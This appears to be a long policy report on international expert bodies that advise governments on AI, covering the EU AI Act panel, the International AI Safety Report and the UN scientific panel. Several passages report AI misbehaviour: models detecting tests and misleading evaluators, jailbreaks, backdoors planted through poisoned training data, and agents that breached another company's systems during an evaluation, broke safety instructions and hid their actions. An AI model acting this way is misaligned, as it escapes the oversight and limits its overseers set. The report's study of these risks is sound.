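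Suppose a panel member learns that a new model can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls European waterworks. She can begin drafting an alert without anyone's permission. The alert must name a contact at the company, set out the facts and give reasons. If 31 members vote for it, the AI Office has two weeks from the day the file is complete to decide how to respond. It can demand documents from the company, have the model tested, request measures to reduce the risk, or close the alert without doing anything.

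The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but it covers only expenses for members who prepare an alert on their own initiative. An expert with a full-time job may well put the paid work first. That would be a pity, because the alert was designed for dangers that the AI Office has missed.

The panel took almost fifteen months to set up after the regulation was adopted. Applications closed on 14 September 2025 and the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel was in place two months before the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models, in August 2026.

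Once the panel existed, it could respond within weeks. On 9 October it held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Members also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether newer models are becoming harder to monitor. They then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a press report that the Commission also asked about the difficulty of monitoring new models, which the panel had discussed. The Commission has not said which questions came from members, so the panel's influence is hard to measure.

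On 23 November the panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and invited them to suggest topics. They spent the afternoon planning initial work on testing methods, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions no qualified alert. Six months after its appointment, the panel had helped with an investigation already under way, but it had not publicly used its power to issue qualified alerts, which sets it apart from an ordinary advisory committee.

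### The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, created a Scientific Advisory Board in August 2023 to advise him and his senior managers on all areas of science. According to the United Nations, the board's original members were seven eminent scholars, the chief scientists of UN agencies, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and the head of the UN University. Eleven scientific institutions support the members. The UN MPTF Office, which administers pooled UN funds, says these institutions have more than 200,000 scientists in total. The Secretary-General's office and the UN University supply the board's staff.

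Under its terms of reference (United Nations, 2025), the Board is to give "rapid advice" on emerging issues. Its two co-chairs work with the Secretary-General on priorities, and small groups can meet on a specific question. Members are unpaid and must declare conflicts of interest and keep their discussions confidential. Some advice therefore never becomes public, which may make it franker but means other scientists cannot check it.

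The public sees the UN Scientific Advisory Board's work mainly in its science briefs. Board members choose the subjects on the advice of the Secretary-General, and staff then consult the members, the network institutions and outside experts. In a pilot project, specialist units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda have also summarised existing research for some briefs. These units search the literature systematically, which reduces the risk that a brief reflects only what its authors happened to have read.

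In autumn 2024 the International Science Council asked for nominations of experts on five of the Board's priorities, including how to verify claims about AI systems. Nominations closed on 26 November 2024, and the Board published its brief on verifying frontier AI six and a half months later, on 13 June 2025. Briefs on the other four subjects appeared six to twelve months after the deadline. The Board may well advise Guterres more quickly in private, but its published briefs take nearly as long as the European advisers' much larger opinion.

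The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *AI Deception*, published on 19 March 2026, reviews the subject and then calls for shared testing standards and earlier international action. Its summary page lists seven works for further reading. Bengio, who was a founding member of the Board, is the lead author of two of them, including the 2025 Safety Report. The brief, like the UN AI panel's report, is therefore not fully independent of the Safety Report.

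By March 2026 the UN also had its new AI panel, which writes for every government and can publish its own thematic briefs. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel calls the Board a separate, internal group for the Secretary-General and senior UN leaders. The two could easily cover the same topics, though for different audiences.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments had tried to create an international panel on AI before. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, called for an IPCC for AI, and that December France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI. The United States refused to join because its officials feared the panel would add bureaucracy and hold back innovation. The founders renamed it the Global Partnership on AI and gave it a more practical role. The United States joined in May 2020, partly to counter China's influence, and the partnership started work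 that June with 14 countries and the EU as members.

The partnership kept little of the climate model. Its experts worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They ran projects and wrote reports on subjects that they and the member governments found useful. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, hosted the secretariat. The partnership never published a regular assessment of the science, so ministers had no single source for what researchers as a whole thought about a risk.

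The partnership also overlapped with the OECD's work. The OECD had agreed principles for AI in 2019 and opened an online observatory of AI policies in 2020, and it had its own network of experts. In July 2024 governments merged the two efforts under the partnership's name, with 44 member countries that do not include China.

At the OECD, committees of government officials set the programme of work. Staff do much of the writing with help from the experts, and a committee normally has to clear a paper before publication. This procedure gives officials more control over the text than the Commission has over what its chief scientific advisers write. But the OECD is good at comparing national policies and agreeing definitions that governments then use. For example, the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

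American resistance only partly explains the partnership's fate. The founders also never gave the experts one recurring question to answer. A body that freely chooses its projects and has no fixed report can do useful work for years without becoming governments' usual source for an overview.

### National AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies whose main work is testing AI models and developing methods for doing so, rather than giving expert advice. Britain and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. A year later, nine countries and the EU launched an international network of them in San Francisco. In December 2025 its members gave it a name that better describes its work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

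In one joint exercise, institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, to see whether safeguards that worked in English also worked in other languages. They compared human evaluators' judgements with those of an AI model grading the same answers. Such exercises produce new data that an advisory body can assess.

The institutes' staff work for their governments, which can decide what they study and publish. That arrangement suits a testing laboratory, which needs legal authority, secure computers and companies' confidential information. It suits an advisory body less well, because an official who reports that an AI company the government favours has a dangerous product is criticising their employer's policy. An institute can still advise its own ministers, and it will often know more than outside experts. The AI Office, which represents the EU in the network,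 can both compare testing methods with other governments and ask its scientific panel what the results mean.

### Who chooses the question?

Advisory networks produce relevant advice because policymakers are already waiting for it. Vestager's question led to a proposal for an institute, and the Commission later set up something very similar. The AI Act's panel supplied questions for an investigation that was already in progress. In both cases, the experts knew in advance who would read their work and roughly what the reader could do with it. An IPCC report, by contrast, has to attract the attention of officials who may be busy with something else.

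The same arrangement lets the client define the problem. Vestager asked how to accelerate the responsible uptake of AI in science, which assumes that faster uptake is desirable. The advisers discussed risks, including poor data and the concentration of AI in a few companies, but their task was to help adoption go well. A group asked whether some fields should slow down might have looked for different evidence. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, a separate body of companies, civil society groups and academics, also works from a list its client provides. In November 2026 the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and the members discussed either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Both are good subjects, but outsiders cannot easily tell which others the AI Office considered and left out.

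Sometimes policymakers don't ask at all. The European Commission's chief scientific advisers, its main channel for independent scientific advice, gave their first opinion on AI in 2024, after fourteen on other subjects. By then the Commission had proposed the AI Act, the EU's most important law on AI, in April 2021, and EU lawmakers had reached a political agreement on it in December 2023. The Commission did have other advice, notably from a group of 52 experts that it convened in 2018.

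Several bodies let experts start work without waiting for policymakers to ask. The Commission's ethics advisers can take up a subject on their own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The UN Board's network institutions can scan for new developments every year. The AI Act's panel has the strongest power of this kind, because the AI Office must respond to its qualified alerts.

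However, the panel's right to start work is of limited use, because most of its members have other jobs and the AI Office can refuse their requests for company data. The panel is most likely to send a useful alert when the evidence is already public or when someone inside a company decides to talk to its members.

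## How is a short-cycle expert report on AI written?

As host of the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Britain chose Bengio to chair the Safety Report. He is a professor at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, and he has led every edition.

The team published an interim report six months after the summit and presented it at the next one, in Seoul. The first full report came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris, and the second on 3 February 2026, shortly before one in Delhi. Between the two full reports, the team issued two short Key Updates, on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The contributor lists show that the project has grown.

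| Edition | Writers | Who nominated the advisory panel | Companies that reviewed it | Civil society and research bodies that reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 17 | 30 countries, EU, UN | None | A few, all based in the UK |
| First report, January 2025 | 30 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 14 | 19 |
| First Key Update, October 2025 | 18 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | None listed | None listed |
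| Second Key Update, November 2025 | 13 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | None listed | None listed |
| Second report, February 2026 | 33 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | 18 | 30 |

Press coverage gives larger totals. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), credits 75 experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), credits 96: 30 writers, the chair, 32 senior advisers he appointed, and 33 people nominated by governments and international organisations. The advisers and nominees, about two-thirds of the total, could comment on the text but had no power to decide it.

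### From first plan to final text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) is a short set of rules for writing the first report. The chair has the final say on the scope, the members of the writing group and the wording. Bengio and colleagues describe a more collective arrangement in the 2026 edition, where the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content under the chair's leadership. Governments only advise under either description.

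The 2026 edition took about a year. From February to July 2025, Bengio planned it with Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who had led the work on the previous edition. He then worked with two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads and 28 other writers, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks. Twenty of the 33 had not written for the 2025 edition.

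Specialists outside the team read early drafts of the sections. The team then combined the sections and sent the full draft to the senior advisers, the advisory panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Writers consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate". Unlike the IPCC's rules, the 2024 rules don't require them to answer every comment or publish their answers. This saves a great deal of work, but outsiders can't find out why the writers rejected an objection.

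Governments contribute through the Expert Advisory Panel, which should meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. Some members are officials, such as Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, whom the United States nominated for the interim and 2025 reports. China nominated a scientist, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, who works for Sony. According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel gave "technical feedback only", so a country's presence on the panel does not mean that its government agrees with the findings.

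Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He invited them to submit evidence for the next edition because they had driven most of the recent advances and published research on the risks. By 2026 the company reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The secretariat is split between the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Its staff handle recruitment, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits. Government employees are therefore involved in producing the text, though Bengio writes that Britain agreed to give the scientists "complete independence".

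The rules also allow the writers to cite research that has not been peer-reviewed, since waiting for journals would make the report much less current. To help readers judge such sources, the reference lists put an asterisk next to any item published by an AI company and any preprint with at least half of its authors from AI companies.

The panel sees an almost final version of the report. If members still object, the chair decides the text and offers to print their objections. He then publishes the report without a plenary or a vote.

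### Why a yearly report needed updates

Work on the first full report stopped on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better than its predecessors on difficult tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. Bengio said that until recently he had thought a breakthrough on one of those tests was out of reach. There was no time to revise nearly 300 pages, so he added a two-page chair's note at the front, asking readers to remember that AI had become more capable since the team assessed the risks.

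A note could cover an eight-week gap but not a year-long one. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that models like o3 had gone from a recent development with uncertain implications to tools that millions of people used every day. A government official who relied on the January report would have known little about these models.

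For the chair's note in January, Bengio had only OpenAI's early test results for o3 and no public information on how it handled real work. Nine months later, the October update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) explained where the improvement came from. Developers were rewarding models for reaching correct answers to hard problems and letting them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before replying. Earlier gains had come mainly from building larger models.

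The update also reported that by August 2025 the best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete half the time had grown in a year from 18 minutes of a person's work to over two hours. The team gave reasons to be careful with such scores, including a study in which models' results fell by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the questions. The update also noted that wages and employment figures had hardly changed.

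Two findings were directly relevant to safety policy. Leading developers had released their newest models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. A few laboratory studies had also found models recognising that they were being tested and misleading their evaluators. If this happens outside the laboratory, regulators can rely less on the tests that companies run before release.

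The November *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) assessed how well the safeguards worked. According to developers' own figures, attackers who had ten attempts to trick a model with specially written inputs succeeded about half the time, though the rate was falling. Attackers could also plant a hidden weakness in a model by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to its training data. For models that anyone can download, the update reported that users could undo some protective training with fewer than 100 examples. At least 12 companies had published plans for managing severe risks, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

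Much of this material went into the February 2026 report, but some definitions changed, which affects comparisons between the editions. The October update gave over two hours as the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete, while the 2026 report gives about half an hour. The later figure is lower because it counts only tasks that systems can complete "reliably", which is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time.

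The Key Updates improved the report's speed less than their name suggests. Both came out in the last four months before the second edition, and the November one came out only ten weeks before it. An official who needed an overview in the summer of 2025 still had nothing newer than the chair's note. The updates also had a lighter review. The advisory panel gave feedback and the team thanked a few individual experts, but no companies or civil society groups appear as reviewers. Lighter review seems reasonable for a short paper on recent evidence, but an update would be more useful if the team published it in the middle of the year.

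### How the writers handle disagreement

The UK government's rules require the writers to state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. On the pace of progress, for example, Bengio wrote in the interim report that some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or even likely, and he did not propose a compromise between the two views. For the 2026 edition, the team drew on OECD scenarios and on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, to describe three plausible paths to 2030: progress slows or stops, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically because AI begins to accelerate its own development.

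Members of the advisory panel can also record objections under their own names. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so in the interim report. He found its general tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. In a second objection, he called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission and asked for more on education, democracy and the spread of information. Bengio printed both objections in a section called "Differing views".

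At an IPCC plenary, a delegate with the same complaint could have blocked each pessimistic sentence until the others agreed to change it. Seoighe could not do that, but readers could see his criticism in plain words, which they rarely can when governments negotiate a text in private. The rules give only panel members the right to a printed dissent, not writers or outside reviewers.

Neither of the full reports has a section on differing views. Panel members may have been satisfied, or may have preferred not to disagree with the chair in public. The rules also allow them to record objections in footnotes.

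### Which governments backed each edition

A government backs the report by nominating someone to the panel and letting the team list the country. Thirty countries, including China, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and the United States, did so for both the interim report and the first full edition. The EU and the UN also nominated members from the start, and the OECD did so for the 2025 edition.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations, but no longer the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked why. The US government may have disliked something in the text, but it was also leaving other international bodies at the time, including the World Health Organization.

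The refusal did not stop publication, because the procedure gives no country a veto. The report probably lost little expertise either, since researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology remained among the writers and the big American developers still reviewed the draft. It mainly lost political standing. Other governments can no longer present the findings as a common starting point for talks with the United States, and Bengio said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

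### Is the report too narrow?

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology praises the 2025 edition's account of the problems but objects to its focus on technical solutions. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that treats accidents as failures of a whole organisation, not just of a component. In this view, a reliable AI model is not necessarily safe. For example, if a hospital buys a model that reads scans correctly 98% of the time and then dismisses half of the radiologists who used to check the results, patients are in more danger even though the model is as reliable as before.

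The team partly addressed this criticism. The 2025 edition's chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management" in the 2026 edition, with a new section on how society can resist harm from AI and recover from it. Dobbe was one of the informal reviewers of that edition.

In another respect, the 2026 report is narrower than the one he criticised. After what Bengio calls extensive consultation, the team limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Some of these problems already harm people, so someone who reads only the Safety Report could come away thinking that all the serious dangers come from the most capable systems.

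Bengio explains the change by saying that rigorous analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN AI panel would cover the broader questions. The panel's July 2026 report did cover several of them, including human rights, the environment and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The division of labour therefore looks sensible, provided that the UN panel continues and officials read both reports.

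### Does too much depend on the chair?

Bengio decides the scope, picks the writers and settles disputes, and he also holds strong public views on the subject. He has warned since 2023 that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and he runs LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI. In *Yoshua Bengio*, Transformer's interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he had to explain that he was discussing an international agreement on AI as a researcher and not as chair. He also co-chairs the UN panel, so both main international assessments could share any blind spots he has.

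The usual response to concerns about the chair's influence is that he doesn't work alone. His senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares his fears about AI, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor helped write both the 2025 and 2026 editions. The lead writers changed between the two editions, and every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the chair's views. The team can finish in a year in large part because one person has the final say.

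These are real safeguards, but Bengio chose everyone who provides them except the advisory panel and the outside reviewers, and neither group can change the text. There is no sign that he has abused his position. But the first recorded complaint, Seoighe's, was about gloominess, which is the direction a critic would expect Bengio to lean. A co-chair with a different outlook would make the report harder to dismiss and need not slow it down much.

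### Have governments used it?

Governments have helped to publicise the report. Panel members are expected to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, which lists the members. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarises the findings on its page *International AI safety report 2026* and names the Australians who contributed. Ministers from South Korea, France and India each wrote a foreword to the edition that appeared before their country's summit.

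The UN AI panel built on the report's "evidence dilemma". In April 2025, more than a hundred researchers met in Singapore, with its government's support, and used the report as the basis for a list of research priorities in AI safety.

The report is harder to connect to a particular law or decision. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on the new edition at the Delhi summit, where Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, joined Bengio. She compared Singapore's position to its role in aviation, where it builds no aircraft but has to care whether they are safe because it runs a major airport. She said policymakers have to turn what they learn about safety into "operable guardrails" such as standards and laws. She mentioned a Singaporean law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated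 images when notified, but parliament had passed it the year before and she did not credit the report with it.

Part of the difficulty is that the summits produce voluntary declarations, not treaties. Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect a treaty to come out of Delhi and hoped for informal coordination instead. The ban on recommendations also leaves ministers to work out the next step themselves. According to Digital Watch's summary of the session, Bengio suggested that scientists could set out several policy options and their likely consequences without choosing between them. That would give a minister like Teo more guidance, but it would also start a new argument about the chair's influence over which options are included.

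### A mandate that has to be renewed

The 2024 rules covered only the interim report and the first full one. Under them, the secretariat was to "explore options" for continuing after 2024, and the panel's membership was to be reviewed after every summit. The IPCC, by contrast, continues from one cycle to the next without having to be re-established.

The looser arrangement let the team narrow its scope and invent the Key Updates without asking a plenary. The summits have also given the team firm deadlines, which it has more or less kept. The first full report was due at the end of 2024 and came out a month late. But each host brings its own priorities. The summits have gone from an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to an "AI Action Summit" in Paris and an "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi, and a future host might have little interest in a report on extreme risks.

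In early 2025 the UK government (2025) announced that it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It also said that Bengio would remain chair for 2025. Both arrangements were still in place when the second edition appeared in February 2026. In Delhi that month Bengio said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting". That was a personal promise, and a third edition would also need a host, money for its staff and governments willing to nominate advisers.

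## How was the UN's scientific panel on AI designed, and what has it produced?

The UN AI panel is based on a General Assembly resolution. Every member state has a vote in the Assembly, and only the Assembly can change the panel's terms. Unlike the Safety Report, the panel does not need a willing summit host. Governments took eleven months to agree on the resolution, and its successive drafts show how much freedom they were prepared to give the panel's 40 scientists.

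### From a proposal to a resolution

An advisory body on AI reported to Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in 2023 and 2024. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended creating the panel, according to *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). Dignum, one of the panel's sharper critics, was a member of the advisory body.

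Governments took up the proposal in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. They promised to create a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and other groups would discuss how to respond. Costa Rica and Spain then led the talks on how the two would work.

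The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which came out of consultations in January and February that year, described a more active panel than the one that now exists. The panel would have watched for new developments, issued early warnings and started its own research on gaps in countries' ability to use AI. A selection committee would have overseen nominations, the panel would have published in all six official UN languages, and the Dialogue could have suggested subjects for assessment.

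None of these provisions is in the final resolution, which confines the panel to existing research. The panel has still adopted some of them in practice. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six languages, but the full text only in English and French. The panel has also promised to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and says it is ready to accept new tasks from member states.

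Negotiators revised the draft resolution at least four times. The table compares the second, third and fourth revisions with the text that governments adopted, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| Subject | Second revision | Third revision (June 2025) | Fourth revision (July 2025) | Final text (26 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
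| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to declare them | Candidates must declare them | Same | Same |
| Sessions with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Same | Same |
| Working groups | Not mentioned | Allowed | Same | Same |
| Members from one country | No limit | Two at most | No limit | Two at most |
| Members from one employer or institution | No limit | No limit | Two at most | Two at most |
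| Military AI | Mentioned only as outside the compact | Outside the resolution | Outside the panel's activities too | Same |
| Political follow-up | A chapter on AI in the review of the compact | A separate resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Future of the panel | The Assembly "shall" review it | The Assembly "may" decide on its continuation | Same | Same |

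Several of these changes helped the scientists. Merely encouraging candidates to declare their interests would have had little effect, and the right to form working groups meant that 40 people did not have to draft everything together. Governments gained a second yearly session with the panel's leaders. The drafts do not name the countries behind each change, so it is hard to tell, for example, why the limit of two members per country was dropped in July and restored in August.

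Governments became less ambitious about what should follow from the science. In July the draft called for negotiations on a declaration about AI governance, but by August it called only for consultations on "common understandings". Governments can hold such consultations without committing to anything.

### What the resolution provides and what it leaves out

The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They elect up to three vice-chairs, as well as two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs they chose are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

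The panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report each year and may add thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", so it needs nobody's permission to write about a new problem. It must present the annual report at the Global Dialogue, whose dates governments set. Unlike the IPCC, the panel has a recurring deadline in its founding document, which spares its members a dispute like the one over the Seventh Assessment.

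The co-chairs also report to the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Governments can question and criticise them there, but the resolution does not give any government the right to see drafts or change the text.

The exclusion of military AI is hard to apply. In its preliminary report, the panel left out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Suppose a new AI model can find weaknesses in the software that controls a power grid. The panel can assess the danger that criminals will use the model for extortion, but not that an army will use it in a war, though the tests of the model are the same in both cases. When Russia asked that the panel's work be purely non-military, Bengio agreed before the Assembly that military uses fall outside the mandate, but added that criminals and terrorists could use the same capabilities for cyberattacks.

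The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference in its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. By then the panel should have published its preliminary report and one full annual report. The resolution sets no end date, so the panel presumably continues if the Assembly does nothing. The first members serve until early 2029, so governments could reopen the mandate during their terms.

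The resolution contains no rules of procedure, so it does not specify how many members must support a finding or what happens when they disagree. It does not require outside scientists to review drafts or the panel to publish answers to their comments. It also creates no separate plenary of governments to approve outlines and summaries. The members could therefore set their own procedures within weeks and start writing. But outsiders have no published standard for checking the panel's conduct, and a later panel could just as easily drop a good procedure that this one adopted.

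### How the members wrote the preliminary report

The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 from a list Guterres recommended, and they first met in March. They published their report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They called it preliminary because they had no time to cover the whole subject. Ressa told journalists at the launch that they had written it in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to a UN transcript. Its newest evidence was therefore only about a month old at publication.

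Twelve days before publication, Bengio and Ressa had explained their working methods to the Assembly. The transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is the fullest public account of how the panel operates. The members first chose seven themes and set up a working group for each:

- the science of AI and where it may go next
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
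- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the working groups and joined those where they felt they could contribute most. A volunteer in each group kept the work on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. At the in-person meeting in Madrid in April, members also created an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

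In Madrid, members also discussed what to do if one person's strong objection to a finding threatened to stall the whole report. They agreed that each member would read the finished text and give it a "go" or "no-go". A "no-go" would not stop publication, but the panel would record the disagreement at the end of the report. Nobody gave a "no-go" in July. Bengio said members had negotiated until they could accept the text.

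The published report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Ressa, a co-chair of the panel, told the Assembly that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and that readers should take the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Critics of the IPCC have long argued, similarly, that consensus makes its authors too cautious about the worst outcomes. Ressa's warning would be more useful if the report showed how much more concerned some members were.

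The panel's account of the process mentions no outside review. Members checked one another's work, and people from so many disciplines will catch many mistakes, but they all shared a deadline and an interest in meeting it. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a way to consult other experts and interested groups in future.

The report covers a lot for a text produced so quickly. Its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, but it also covers subjects that a group of AI safety specialists might have missed. One example concerns Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one study, machine translation turned the sentence "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into one about intravenous insecticides. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for such high-stakes uses unless they have been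 adapted and tested for the language and culture concerned.

The report also lists seven areas where the panel could not draw confident conclusions. For instance, the panel could not tell whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to faster economic growth, or how likely AI is to help someone deliberately cause a pandemic. Such a list can be as useful to a government as a finding, because it shows where research funding would help most.

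### What governments asked for

At the June briefing, governments wanted different things from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", including some for developing countries. China, in its own statement, also hoped for practical recommendations. India and Switzerland wanted the panel to stay out of policy. India added that risks should not become the panel's sole focus, since AI could help developing countries improve their schools, hospitals and farms.

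Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations. If it did, he said, politics would soon overwhelm it and its members would struggle to stick to the evidence. At the launch, a journalist from the news agency AFP said that climate scientists had described their problem for decades with little effect, and asked whether the panel's silence on policy was a serious limitation. Bengio answered that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep facts and preferences separate.

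His answer is persuasive about the panel's credibility, but it leaves developing countries with a problem. Unlike large countries with their own AI experts, small ones may have nobody to work out what the findings imply for their policies, which is why their diplomats ask the panel for recommendations. Bengio's own suggestion in Delhi, that scientists set out policy options without choosing between them, would help.

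The EU asked how the panel would respond to events between annual reports, and proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, from AI in education to malicious use by non-state groups. The EU and Britain asked how the panel would handle disagreement. Britain also asked how members had shared the drafting with non-members and whether the panel would publish its methodology. The co-chairs explained the sign-off procedure but did not answer the questions about drafting and methodology during the session.

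### The Global Dialogue and the UN's response

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with Estonia and El Salvador as co-chairs. Under the resolution, it brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. South Korea had asked to see the report before the meeting so that delegations could prepare. Delegations had it for five days, which is little time for an official to read a long report and get instructions from their ministry.

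The panel presents its findings to participants, who also discuss themes such as safe AI systems, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries. The co-chairs then write a summary. The resolution does not call for a vote or a negotiated text from the first meeting, so governments could take up the panel's findings or ignore them without recording their choice.

The panel is due to present its first full annual report at the next meeting, in New York in May 2027. The meeting's co-chairs are also to lead consultations among governments on priorities for AI governance. The results will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact shortly afterwards, when the Assembly may also decide whether to keep the panel.

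UN leaders welcomed the preliminary report warmly. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), arguing that they and their citizens will lose influence over the results if AI keeps advancing without common rules. The panel may not draw political conclusions of this kind, and Guterres left the room before the co-chairs presented their findings, "in full respect for the panel's independence". The scientists described the evidence and a politician urged action, as the resolution intended.

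Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a UN statement that the report had put the uneven effects of AI on the record, "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". "Independently verified" is too strong. The panel reviewed other people's studies, many of which rely on information from AI companies, and no outside scientists are known to have checked its draft. Gill also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so he is not a detached judge of its work.

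### The first thematic briefs

The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, as heads of government gathered in New York for the Assembly's annual debate. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, breached another company's computer systems during an evaluation by OpenAI. The preliminary report had listed subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control. The panel set those plans aside because it considered the incident more urgent, and finished the brief within a few months of it.

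In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that three conditions researchers had long warned about were present together in a real system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will remain controllable.

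The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a text its editors have not finished preparing for official publication. The panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the press release mentions no review by outside scientists. The press release also shows signs of haste, repeating most of one sentence in a member's quotation.

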